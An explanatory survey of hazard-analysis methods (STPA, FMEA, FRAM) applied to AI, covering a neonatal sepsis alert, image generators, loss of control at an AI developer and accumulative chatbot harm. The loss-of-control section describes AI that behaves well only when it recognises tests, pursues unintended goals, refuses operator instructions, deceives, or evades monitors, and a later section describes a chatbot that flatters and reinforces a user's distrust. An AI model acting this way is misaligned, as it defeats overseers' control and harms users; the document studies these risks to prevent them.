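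Their list also includes a system that raises too many alarms. This is harder to place, because each alarm may be reasonable on its own. Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include earlier actions, so an analyst can write "the system raises an alarm when the doctor has already answered many false ones". But the form leads analysts to consider one action at a time, so they have to think of how alarms accumulate themselves.

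An entry stays in the table even if an existing safeguard might prevent the harm. A nurse may well notice that a baby is ill when no alert sounds, but the analyst keeps the missing alert in the table because on a busy night the nurse may not. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, likewise describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. The table therefore lists things to prevent but doesn't show how likely each one is.

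### Step 4: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. The analyst starts from one entry in the table and writes it out in full, in five parts: the controller, the way in which the action is unsafe, the action itself, the context and the hazard. The first entry becomes:

> The doctor (controller) does not give (way) an order for a blood culture (action) when a baby has early sepsis (context), which leads to H3, a late diagnosis (hazard).

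The context has to be the true state of the baby. The doctor's belief that the baby is well belongs in a scenario, because it is a possible cause.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes by asking where in the control loop things first go wrong. Applied to this unsafe control action, they give:

- *The feedback is right, but the controller does not act on it.* The system raises an alarm for a baby with sepsis. The doctor has answered a string of false alarms that week, takes this for another and does not order the test.
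- *The feedback is wrong or missing.* A baby has sepsis, but the model calculates a low risk and no alarm sounds. The doctor notices slight signs of illness, treats the silence as evidence against sepsis and puts the signs down to something else.
- *The controller acts, but the action does not arrive.* The doctor orders the test, but the order never reaches the laboratory.
- *The action arrives, but the process does not respond properly.* The laboratory receives the order and the sample but runs the test too late.

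In the last two scenarios, the doctor has done nothing unsafe. Rismani and colleagues focused on the first two kinds of scenario, in which the alert and the doctor affect each other.

A scenario that involves bad feedback needs to explain why the feedback was bad. For the boundary around data collection, Rismani and colleagues listed a hazard that could explain why the model gave no alert, which is that the training data contain clinical measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If doctors who suspect sepsis order an extra blood test, a model trained on those records could learn that babies who have had the test are likely to have sepsis. It would do well on past records, since the doctors were often right, but on the ward it would tend to give no alert until a doctor already suspected sepsis, even though the alert is meant to come before then.

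Tracing a scenario back also shows who could have prevented the death. If the cause lies in the data, the people who prepared them and the people who trained the model probably needed to talk to each other and to doctors. If it lies in how the doctor interpreted the silence, the hospital has to deal with it through staff training or the design of the display. A death can have both causes. The model might have been silent because of its training data, and the baby might still have lived if the doctor had not trusted the silence.

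### How an accurate alert can lead to a death

All of these scenarios can occur even with a good model. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose a ward has 20 babies and a new case of sepsis every 20 days, and the model makes one prediction per baby per day. It catches nine out of ten cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the predictions for babies without sepsis.

Over 200 days the model makes 4,000 predictions, of which ten concern a baby who is developing sepsis. It raises an alarm for nine of these ten, but also raises about 200 false alarms, or one a day. About 95% of its predictions are correct, which would look acceptable in an audit, but only about one alarm in 23 is genuine.

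The ward's doctors could respond to this alert in two dangerous ways. In the first scenario, they might come to expect false alarms and respond slowly to a genuine one. In the second, they might hear that the model catches 90% of cases and relax when it gives no alert. The same doctor could do both, in different weeks. In the second scenario, a baby whom the model misses may be worse off than on a ward with no alert at all, where the slight signs alone might have led the doctor to order a test.

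An audit that compares the model's predictions with patients' records can't detect either problem, because the records don't show how doctors would react to an alert that nobody has used yet. Rismani and colleagues argue that an analyst can see the hazard only by considering the data, the model and the doctor together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. Neither work shows how often doctors overtrust such an alert. STPA can establish that the alert could lead to a death in this way, but finding out how many doctors overtrust it requires observing them as they use it.

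### From scenarios to a safety requirement

PHASE ends with the list of scenarios and does not cover writing safety requirements. *RL-STPA* counts writing them as a fifth step, and a hospital does the analysis mainly to get these requirements.

The quickest way to get a requirement is to invert the unsafe control action. This works for an automatic brake, because engineers can program it to brake after every landing. For the doctor it gives "the doctor must order a blood culture whenever a baby has early sepsis", which no doctor can follow, since the purpose of the test is to find out whether the baby has sepsis. A usable requirement has to address the reason for the omission, so it has to come from a scenario. For the doctor who trusts the model's silence, it could read:

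> Doctors must order a blood culture within one hour for every baby who meets the ward's criteria for suspected sepsis, whether or not the system has raised an alarm.

The hour is only an example. The ward's specialists would have to set the limit, and someone should be able to check whether staff meet it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that helps with breast scans, similarly turns scenarios into requirements that engineers can test, such as time limits, confirmation steps and changes to the display. Here, the hospital could give doctors simulated cases in which the baby is ill and the alert is silent. If they order fewer tests than doctors who have no alert, or order them later, the hospital should not introduce the alert.

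This requirement relies on people following a procedure, and the US Department of Defense ranks procedures among the weakest remedies. The hospital could support it with a design change. If measurements are missing or out of date, the display must state that the model has no current estimate. Otherwise a doctor who sees no alert can't tell whether the patient's risk is low or a sensor has come loose.

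Even together, the two requirements would do little more than restore the level of care the ward had before the alert. They don't help a baby whom the model misses and who shows no signs yet. The hospital could catch more of these babies by making the alert more sensitive, but the extra false alarms would make the first scenario more likely and lead to more unnecessary antibiotics (H2). STPA shows this conflict because it links each scenario to a hazard. It can't determine how sensitive the alert should be, because that depends on how often each outcome occurs and how bad it is.

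### What PHASE changes for AI

PHASE keeps STPA's four steps. Its main additions concern components whose role changes with the setting, which losses analysts consider, and what can change after the analysis. It also draws the system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers have more control over their data and design choices than over what the model learns.

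Rismani and colleagues divide losses into three classes. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property or the environment. *Performance-related* losses, such as wasted time, lost money and a damaged reputation, occur when a system does not do its job well enough. *Sociotechnical* losses are other harms to people and groups, such as a loss of privacy, justice or creative freedom. For the sepsis alert, a baby's death is a safety-critical loss, a doctor's lost credibility is performance-related and a breach of the baby's privacy is sociotechnical.

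The handbook already lets stakeholders name any loss they find unacceptable, so PHASE permits nothing new here, but it can remind analysts of losses they would otherwise miss. Everyone agrees that a crashed aircraft is a loss, but people disagree about which harms from AI matter, and an engineer with a background in aviation might never think of a loss of justice. If the list has a class for such harms and it is empty, a reader can at least ask why. However, PHASE's examples of performance-related losses include user engagement and venture capital, and it recommends listing about four to six losses in all, so an analyst who lists mostly commercial losses has less room for harms to the people the system affects. Leveson and Thomas allow stakeholders to rank losses, which seems wise when a baby's death and damage to a doctor's reputation are on the same list.

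PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after its safeguards were designed. The hospital might retrain the sepsis model on newer records. The new version could be more accurate but raise alarms for different babies or at a different stage of the illness. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version would then judge the new one by outdated habits. The hospital might also extend the alert to babies born at full term, for whom it was not designed.

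Rismani and colleagues go a little too far in describing such scenarios as unique to AI, because the handbook's causes of unsafe control actions already include control algorithms that become inadequate as circumstances change. But the problem is more serious with AI, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody specified, whereas an update to an automatic brake mostly changes what its engineers meant to change. The change may also be hard to notice. PHASE advises analysts to revise their work as the product changes, especially when the control diagram changes, but retraining a model can leave the diagram exactly as it was.

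The other two cases led to very different lists. One is an artificial pancreas, under development in Canada, in which a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) would set a diabetic patient's insulin doses without a person approving them. In the analysis of the device itself, all 17 unsafe control actions amounted to giving too much or too little insulin, and the scenarios included a faulty glucose sensor and a badly designed reward. The patient had no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the program. The other case is image generators that artists use to draft storyboards for videos. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people, ran a workshop with 15, and found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing training data, 16 in combining several models into a product and nine in using it. Many of these concerned people rather than models. In one scenario,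 the team responsible for ethical requirements has too many reviews to finish on time, so the product team goes ahead with old filters, which let harmful images into the training data or remove too many images of some groups.

### Dependence on the analyst, time and the limits of control

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. Analysts choose which people and institutions to put in the diagram, so they can leave some out, as happened with the nurses and parents on the sepsis ward. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds examine the same system and compare their lists. They also want industry standards that define a good analysis.

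Thomas's four classes address part of this problem by giving reviewers a fixed set of places to look for gaps. Thomas reports that the results depend less on who does the analysis. The evaluations include 14 applications, from nuclear power to software at Google, and in every one the new procedure found critical scenarios that analysts had previously overlooked. These results are encouraging, but they come from the procedure's developer, and several of the applications were theses at MIT, where Thomas works. Finding more scenarios also doesn't show that different analysts would find the same ones. A better test of consistency would be to give one system to two teams who cannot confer and count how many of their scenarios match. The classes can't help analysts notice a person who is missing from the diagram, because analysts apply them only to the controllers they have drawn.

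The method also takes time and expertise. For the image generators, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three boundaries, not counting the interviews and the workshop. Thomas's version takes longer to teach, though not necessarily longer to carry out. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the researchers wanted participants to help analyse public-sector algorithms, but they judged STPA too complex and asked participants only to map the system. The researchers later used the maps for a full STPA. Participants in such a project can correct the map, but they have less say over which actions count as unsafe, where their experience might matter just as much. A company with tight deadlines may not even map the system. Rismani and colleagues doubt that a clearer guideline would help much where managers do not provide the staff and money.

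The last limitation comes from STAMP itself, which describes relations between people as control and feedback. This works for a doctor ordering a laboratory test, but it poorly describes two doctors deciding together beside an incubator, or a junior doctor who has doubts about a silent alert but is reluctant to contradict a consultant. The diagram can include a sideways arrow for information passing between colleagues, but the arrow shows only that the junior doctor could speak up. Whether they do may depend on how the consultant reacted last time.

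## What these techniques have found in AI systems

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, and none had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each technique in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and asked participants how they would apply it to an AI system they had already assessed.

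Their first impressions were mostly favourable. Many were used to reading about similar products and brainstorming what could go wrong, and they welcomed a fixed order of steps. They also liked that STPA starts from the people involved and what they could lose. They were less sure where an analysis should stop. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people "to write down a model of the entire system". Others asked how either technique would work for a language model or image generator that has no defined use.

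The companies were a bigger obstacle. Product teams earned credit for launching products, and the people who assessed risks could not always act on what they found. Participants said they would want concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it. They had discussed each technique for only ten minutes, so the interviews are better evidence about working conditions in the industry than about FMEA or STPA.

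### A trial on image generators

The analysis of image generators described earlier supplied some of that evidence. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both techniques, without adapting them, to three stages of an image generator, from preparing the training data to drafting a video with the finished product.

FMEA produced 47 failure modes across the three stages, and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. The two techniques also took about the same time, so neither was clearly more productive.

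Both techniques found that the filter that removes non-English text from the training data could also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. The product would then work less well for artists from those groups. STPA also found problems between teams, such as ethical requirements that arrive too late and a product team that never sees what the output filter has blocked. An analyst who checks the filters one by one could easily miss these problems, because no filter has failed.

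The matching totals mean little, however. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas could carry over from one to the next. The lists were also incomplete by design, and at the first stage the STPA covered only four of the diagram's six control actions. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published research, which confirmed some known problems, such as filters that let sexual images through. That check can't confirm a new finding about how two teams inside a company communicate.

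### Loss of control over AI

Researchers have since applied STPA to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. They use the phrase for very different events, from an AI's sudden escape from a developer's lab to a slow decline in human influence as society comes to depend on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* sorts the possible causes by where they arise in a control loop. The controller is a person or organisation, and the controlled process contains the AI:

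- **The controller's rules for acting.** The people in charge know that they should switch the AI off, but they depend on it too much to do so. Or they relax a safety rule because there have been no accidents, when they may simply have been lucky.
- **The controller's process model.** They underestimate what the AI can do, or trust it with work beyond its abilities. It may also have behaved well in tests only because it could tell that they were tests.
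- **The controlled process.** The AI pursues goals that its designers did not intend, and obeys instructions only when they do not get in the way.
- **The links between them.** Commands or feedback arrive late, incomplete or not at all.

An engineer responsible for one system can look up the possible causes of an effect, and someone who writes rules for AI can look up the effects of a cause, such as the speed at which an AI acts.

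In one scenario, the AI refuses an instruction because obeying it would create a hazard. In STPA's terms, the human's instruction is the unsafe control action, and the refusal prevents harm on that occasion. This fits awkwardly with the idea that safety depends on control. But the operators can no longer be sure that the AI will follow the next instruction, even if that instruction is right.

The classification doesn't estimate how common any of these causes are. The researchers tried it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and many of the entries applied. This was a mild test because the researchers wrote the entries themselves. They left out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that alter their own training. They also cite an earlier STPA of an AI coding agent, which identified causes that less structured methods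 may miss.

Nobody yet knows whether a control diagram is useful for an AI far more capable than the people in charge of it. The researchers compare such an AI to a large organisation, which has a chief executive even though it is collectively more capable than that person. They concede that an AI might act much faster than an organisation and deceive on a larger scale. They suggest that if nobody could control such an AI, trying to model its control might at least persuade its designers not to build it.

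### Three analyses of a generic AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines a more immediate case, in which a company uses its own AI agents to write code. Control is lost when staff can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers used public documents to describe a generic AI developer, assumed it had reasonable safeguards and analysed it with three methods.

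System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a description of how a system is supposed to operate. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate. STECA is designed for systems at an early stage, but it also suits outsiders who have only a company's published plans.

The researchers found four tasks that the published material did not assign to anyone, including assessing catastrophic risks and deciding to pause or restrict the AI's use. The material named a controller who could extend a deployment but none who could cut one back. A real company may well have assigned these tasks to somebody, but outsiders can't verify it. This matters especially for the risk assessments because California law requires them.

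In one scenario from the STPA, the safety team orders an AI agent to stop only after the agent has done harm. The team may have understood the danger at once but had to follow a slow approval procedure, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. The stop command works and nobody makes a mistake, so testing the command alone would not reveal the delay.

The third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), is used to find hazards that arise from ordinary variation. The analyst lists the activities that keep a system running, how each varies in normal work, and what could happen if several vary at once. At the generic developer, one set of policies governs the AI's permissions, the monitoring of its behaviour and the human review of its work. Over some months, staff might grant a few more exceptions, drop some alerts that have never caught anything and review more work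 in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but together they could let the same problem pass every check. Multiplying the checks' failure probabilities in a fault tree would wrongly treat the failures as independent, the same mistake as assuming that a radiologist and a model err independently.

The researchers also considered reviewers who read the AI's explanation of its work along with the work itself. Even careful reviewers may then check whether the AI did what it set out to do, and not whether that was a good idea.

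FRAM is meant for work that the analyst has observed, but the researchers had only documents. They could therefore describe how safeguards might erode, but could not tell whether any were eroding. The method also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do a good job, which would be wrong for an AI that was deliberately evading its monitors. The researchers reported discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

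They recommend that developers publish summary figures on how well their safeguards are working and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. An auditor who could also talk to staff might find out who has the authority to pause a deployment. One who spent several months inside the company could watch how staff review the AI's work, which is the kind of observation a FRAM analysis requires.

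### Comparing the techniques

These analyses all demonstrate what a method can find, but they do not show that using it prevents accidents. That is hard to establish even in older industries. Rismani and colleagues note that carmakers and medical device manufacturers adopted safety engineering alongside new regulation and organisational changes, which makes it difficult to tell how much hazard analysis contributed.

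It is easier to compare how much each technique finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students to derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system, and the average results were:

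| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

On these figures, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in about 23% more time. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to use.

The experiment's results favour STPA, but it was small. The 21 analysts worked in groups that each handed in a joint list, so the experiment compared only nine lists. The groups had two hours for each analysis and used nearly all of it with STPA, so they might have found more in a longer session. However, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme from *Engineering a Safer World*, the book in which Leveson sets out STAMP, and that scheme may suit STPA best. They also counted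 requirements without weighing their importance.

The shares in the first row add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the lists together without removing duplicates. If so, the shares don't show how far the techniques' results overlap, and STPA could have found everything the other two did or none of it. An engineer deciding whether to use two techniques on one system would want to know the overlap.

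Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team identified hazards, particularly those involving software and human factors, that a standard aerospace process, which includes fault trees and FMEA, had omitted. This agrees with the students' results, but Leveson developed STPA and is not a neutral judge of it.

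*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development of a machine learning model and breaks down its functions more finely. DeepSTPA identified hazards that STPA had missed, but it was more complicated and took longer. An analyst can be expected to find more hazards when the diagram has more control actions to analyze, so the number of hazards alone is not a good way to judge a technique.

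### Agreement between analysts

Who does the analysis may matter as much as which technique they use. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, in which staff individually scored 34 failure modes. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. Scoring a failure's severity as 8 instead of 2 quadruples its risk priority number if the other scores are the same. The staff agreed on final scores at a meeting, where they also removed two failure modes and added four.

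Pooling several people's results can also help find risks. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, a method for assessing risks across a whole work system, by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. This supports the suggestion made for PHASE that analysts with different backgrounds should examine the same system.

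The evidence for methods based on STAMP is no stronger. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and Walker compared three accident analysis methods, one based on STAMP, with an expert analysis. All three achieved moderate results, which the researchers considered less than satisfactory. In a similar test, participants identified more risks with STPA than with two other methods, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate.

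These tests treat the expert's analysis as the right answer, so a participant who notices a real hazard that the expert overlooked gets a worse score. Comparing an analysis with what goes wrong in practice avoids this problem. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the findings of two hospital teams, which had each carried out an FMEA for the same two antibiotics, with the incidents that staff had reported. An AI developer could do the same with its own incident records, although a harm that builds up slowly might never appear in them.

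Some disagreement is unavoidable, because analysts have to decide what counts as a loss or a controller. The researchers who analysed the generic AI developer think others would plausibly draw a different diagram from the same documents and find different hazards. They present their results as one defensible application of each method.

### Hazard analysis with language models

Those researchers also had a language model suggest loss scenarios, which a second copy then grouped. They warned that this can skew which scenarios an analyst considers and does not guarantee full coverage. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of stakeholders and listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model analysed all the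 losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

People still had to decide which of the 50 hazards to address. One hazard was the app recommending trails in hazardous conditions or ecologically sensitive areas, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. They picked three others for the next step: poor personalisation, no central monitoring and no way for users to withdraw consent. This selection was only meant to illustrate the method, and a hiker might have prioritised different hazards.

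How well the models do depends on the task. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses by engineers and researchers. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a different task, rating risks, using hazard analyses from the car industry. All the analyses concerned a car that produces drive force when it should not. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough, and levels A to D impose increasingly strict requirements.

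The models were very good at identifying who was at risk but much worse at describing how the accident would happen, where the best score was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a model left out that the car in front was 33 metres away, which affects whether the driver could stop in time.

The models were also poor at assigning safety levels. The best model got 53% right, and the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules based on facts such as speed and distance. These rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at assigning the safety level, and 13 at rating how well people could avoid the harm.

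The most worrying errors are those that make a hazard look harmless. These were more common when the models had to write out their reasoning before giving a rating, which a reviewer might reasonably expect to make the rating more trustworthy. With only a few worked examples, the models gave the lowest level, QM, to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed at A, B or C. With written reasoning as well, the rate was 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

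Models sometimes erred in the other direction and rated a hazard too high. In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour and already slowing down. The car would need at least three seconds to reach them, and the engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision. The model judged that the driver could not, which raised the level from B to D.

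Two of the engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, although they were checking existing work and had trained together beforehand. Stronger models than the nine tested are now available and may do better, but a carmaker would have to measure their performance before relying on them.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue that a tool for drafting hazard analyses needs its own hazard analysis, and they used STPA to carry one out. Such a tool might cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a requirement too vague to test. Somebody might also send out its report before correcting known errors. They built a tool that creates a blank entry for each of the four ways in which each control action can be unsafe. The tool's model has to fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model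 from skipping entries, but it doesn't help if the diagram of the system leaves someone out, such as a nurse.

Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with models from five companies and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Measuring how far two models agreed was difficult. An early version of the tool compared the labels on entries, and reported total disagreement when two models had merely given the same controller different names. Later they compared the words in each entry, and then its meaning. For most kinds of entry, comparing meaning showed 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than comparing words. Anyone comparing the work of two human teams would also have to decide when two differently worded hazards are the same.

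The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design. They had already derived eight rules for governing such tools, including one to keep a record of every request to the model. A stronger pair of models arrived at all eight, but a weaker pair arrived at only three. A company using the weaker pair would still receive a report that looked complete because every entry was filled in.

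## How acute and chronic harms differ

Fault trees, FMEA and STPA mostly help analysts find a moment when something goes wrong, such as a missed bleed or a late blood test, but chronic harm has no such moment. Toxicologists and occupational health specialists met this problem long before AI researchers did, and they use separate tests and limits for acute and chronic harm.

### One dose or many

To test a chemical for acute toxicity, toxicologists usually give animals a single dose and watch them for two weeks. To test it for chronic toxicity, they give smaller doses regularly for a year or more. They need both tests because a chemical can look harmless after one dose and still cause disease after hundreds.

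A roofer faces both acute and chronic harms. They could fall off the roof, or develop silicosis, a scarring of the lungs, after years of breathing in silica dust from cutting concrete tiles with a power saw.

| | Acute: a fall from the roof | Chronic: silicosis from tile dust |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Sudden | Gradual |
| Trigger | One event, such as a slip | No single event |
| Exposure | One slip is enough | Depends on how much dust, how often and for how long |
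| Delay | Seconds | Usually years |
| Attribution | Investigators can examine the edge and the ladder | The worker may have cut tiles for several employers |
| Reversibility | A broken wrist heals, but a death is final | The scars are permanent |

These features usually go together, but not always. Somebody who takes an overdose of paracetamol may feel fairly well for a day before their liver starts to fail. The harm is delayed but still acute, because a single dose causes it. Reversibility is the least reliable guide, since some acute harm is permanent at once, while chronic harm often starts out reversible and becomes permanent before anybody notices. Employers therefore measure the dust in the air rather than waiting for workers to cough. For many airborne substances, regulators set one limit on average exposure over an eight-hour shift and a higher limit for any 15-minute period.

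*Affective AI Safety* (2026), which deals with the emotional effects of language models, makes a similar distinction. *Single-turn harm* occurs when a wrongful answer causes extreme emotion or a crisis, and testers can look for such answers. *Multi-turn harm* develops over many conversations in which no single answer is wrongful. A user may come to depend on the system or feel responsible for looking after it.

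### The UK's two risk assessments

The UK Government assesses acute and chronic risks separately. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as discrete events, such as floods, that require an emergency response. It defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years.

The National Risk Register covers acute risks. For each risk, officials describe the worst plausible version, rate its impact from 1 to 5 and estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for deliberate acts. They give a new pandemic the highest impact rating and a likelihood of 5–25%.

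The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the use and capability of AI. It assesses 25 of them, because the work on end-to-end encryption was still under review. The Government found probabilistic assessment less effective for these risks because they are systemic and enduring. For example, AI already affects some jobs, so it makes little sense to ask how likely it is to do so in the next five years. It is better to ask how many jobs it will change, how fast, and what else will be happening to the people who hold them.

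The Government's analysts also reviewed published research and had experts challenge their conclusions. To explore how each risk might develop, they used existing scenarios or, where there were none, held workshops. For AI, they separated short-term trajectories, such as growing mistrust among people who have lost their jobs, from longer-term uncertainties, such as how many jobs will be lost. Finally, they mapped which risks make others worse or better.

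The map can help officials choose where to act. For example, the dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. The Government concludes that tackling other risks will do little to reduce this one, which therefore needs its own measures. But the number of links doesn't show how strong they are, and the analysis doesn't rank the 26 risks by size, so it is of limited help to a minister who can fund work on only one.

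Chronic risks also make acute ones more likely and more serious. Climate change makes severe weather more common, and antimicrobial resistance makes disease outbreaks harder to contain. Officials who update the register must now give evidence of how chronic risks worsen the acute events they are responsible for. A hospital could do the same with its fault tree. Suppose radiologists who have worked with a model for years get out of practice at finding bleeds unaided, and their miss rate on the bleeds the model misses rises from 60% to 80%. Losing practice harms no patient directly, but the chance that the model and the radiologist both miss a bleed rises from 6 to 8 in 1,000.

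AI is hard to classify as either an acute or a chronic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its acute risks, although AI could worsen accidents and cyber attacks. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register covered loss of control. A sudden loss of control would still be an acute event by the Government's definition.

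### A model of accumulation

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the chatbot keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the person accepts and tailors its reassurance to them. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that every chatbot behaves this way.

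A simple model with invented numbers shows how such answers could add up. Let *x* be how far the person's distrust of others has risen above its starting level, on a scale where harm begins at 3. Each use adds 0.01, the person makes 10 uses a day, and 2% of the accumulated shift fades every day:

x(tomorrow) = 0.98 × x(today) + 10 × 0.01

At first hardly anything fades, and *x* grows by about 0.1 a day. The daily loss rises with *x*, so growth slows and *x* tends to 5, where the daily loss of 0.02 × 5 equals the daily gain of 0.1. After *n* days the level is 5 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ), which passes 3 on day 46.

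| Uses a day | Level that x tends to | Day on which x passes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Never |
| 6 | 3 | Never |
| 7 | 3.5 | 97 |
| 10 | 5 | 46 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 |

The rate of use matters more here than the total. A person who averages 10 uses a day passes the threshold after 460 uses, while a person who averages 4 a day can continue indefinitely, at 1,460 uses a year, without exceeding 2.

A tester who examines one answer sees a shift of 0.01, which is 1/300 of the harmful level of 3. In a four-week trial with 10 uses a day, *x* would reach only about 2.2, so testers would find no harm unless they extended the trend. Averaging across users can also hide harm. If nine users in ten make 4 uses a day and the tenth makes 10, the average level settles at 2.3, even though one user in ten is far above 3.

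The arithmetic of acute risk is simpler:

expected number of harmful events = number of uses × probability of harm per use

Suppose each use has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. A thousand people who use the system 4 times a day and 400 people who use it 10 times a day both make 4,000 uses a day, so each group can expect about 1.5 dangerous answers a year. In the accumulation model, everyone in the smaller group passes the threshold and no one in the larger group does. Halving the probability of a dangerous answer halves the expected number of them, whereas halving the shift per use prevents the chronic harm altogether, because it lowers the level for 10 uses a day to 2.5, which is below the threshold.

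This affects how people should read harm statistics. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adjusts estimates of harm for the amount of use. In its case study of conversational AI and self-harm, incidents increased but use increased faster, which suggests that the systems became safer per use. The adjustment makes sense for acute harm. For chronic harm, it also matters whether the extra use comes from new people or from the same people using the system more, and a rate per use doesn't show which.

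In the model, how often a person uses the chatbot doesn't depend on its effect on them. If someone instead starts with 4 uses a day and adds one for each unit of *x*, because they distrust their friends and have fewer people to talk to, *x* tends to 4 rather than 2 and passes the threshold of 3 on day 138. Someone else might start with 10 uses a day but cut two for each unit of *x*, perhaps because a friend has noticed the change. Their *x* levels off at 2.5 and never reaches the threshold.

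### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They argue that it happens when people who discuss or assess safety concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why the slower harms are harder to see:

- *Salience and observability.* A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues. A person's shrinking willingness to consider other views leaves nothing so easy to show.
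- *Attribution.* If somebody becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the chatbot, or both.
- *Measurement.* A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score. A study of people needs a choice of outcome, a period, a baseline and a view on how much change matters. Researchers can look for subgroups that an average hides, but a badly designed search will also turn up false findings.

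Finding no unacceptable answers in a sample therefore doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. Testing longer conversations doesn't solve this if evaluators grade only the final answer.

The argument draws on social media, where a feed can keep someone's view of the world narrow even if every post in it is acceptable. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot might have a stronger effect than a feed because it can write a new argument for one user, remember what that user said last week, and give advice on both work and relationships.

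Some laws also treat each incident separately. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules, by contrast, require financial firms to combine related IT incidents that have the same root cause. Combining incidents would help with a case like the chatbot Grok's, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, because each image is a harm that somebody could report. It would help much less with the person who keeps asking about the disagreement, because that person may never have an incident to report.

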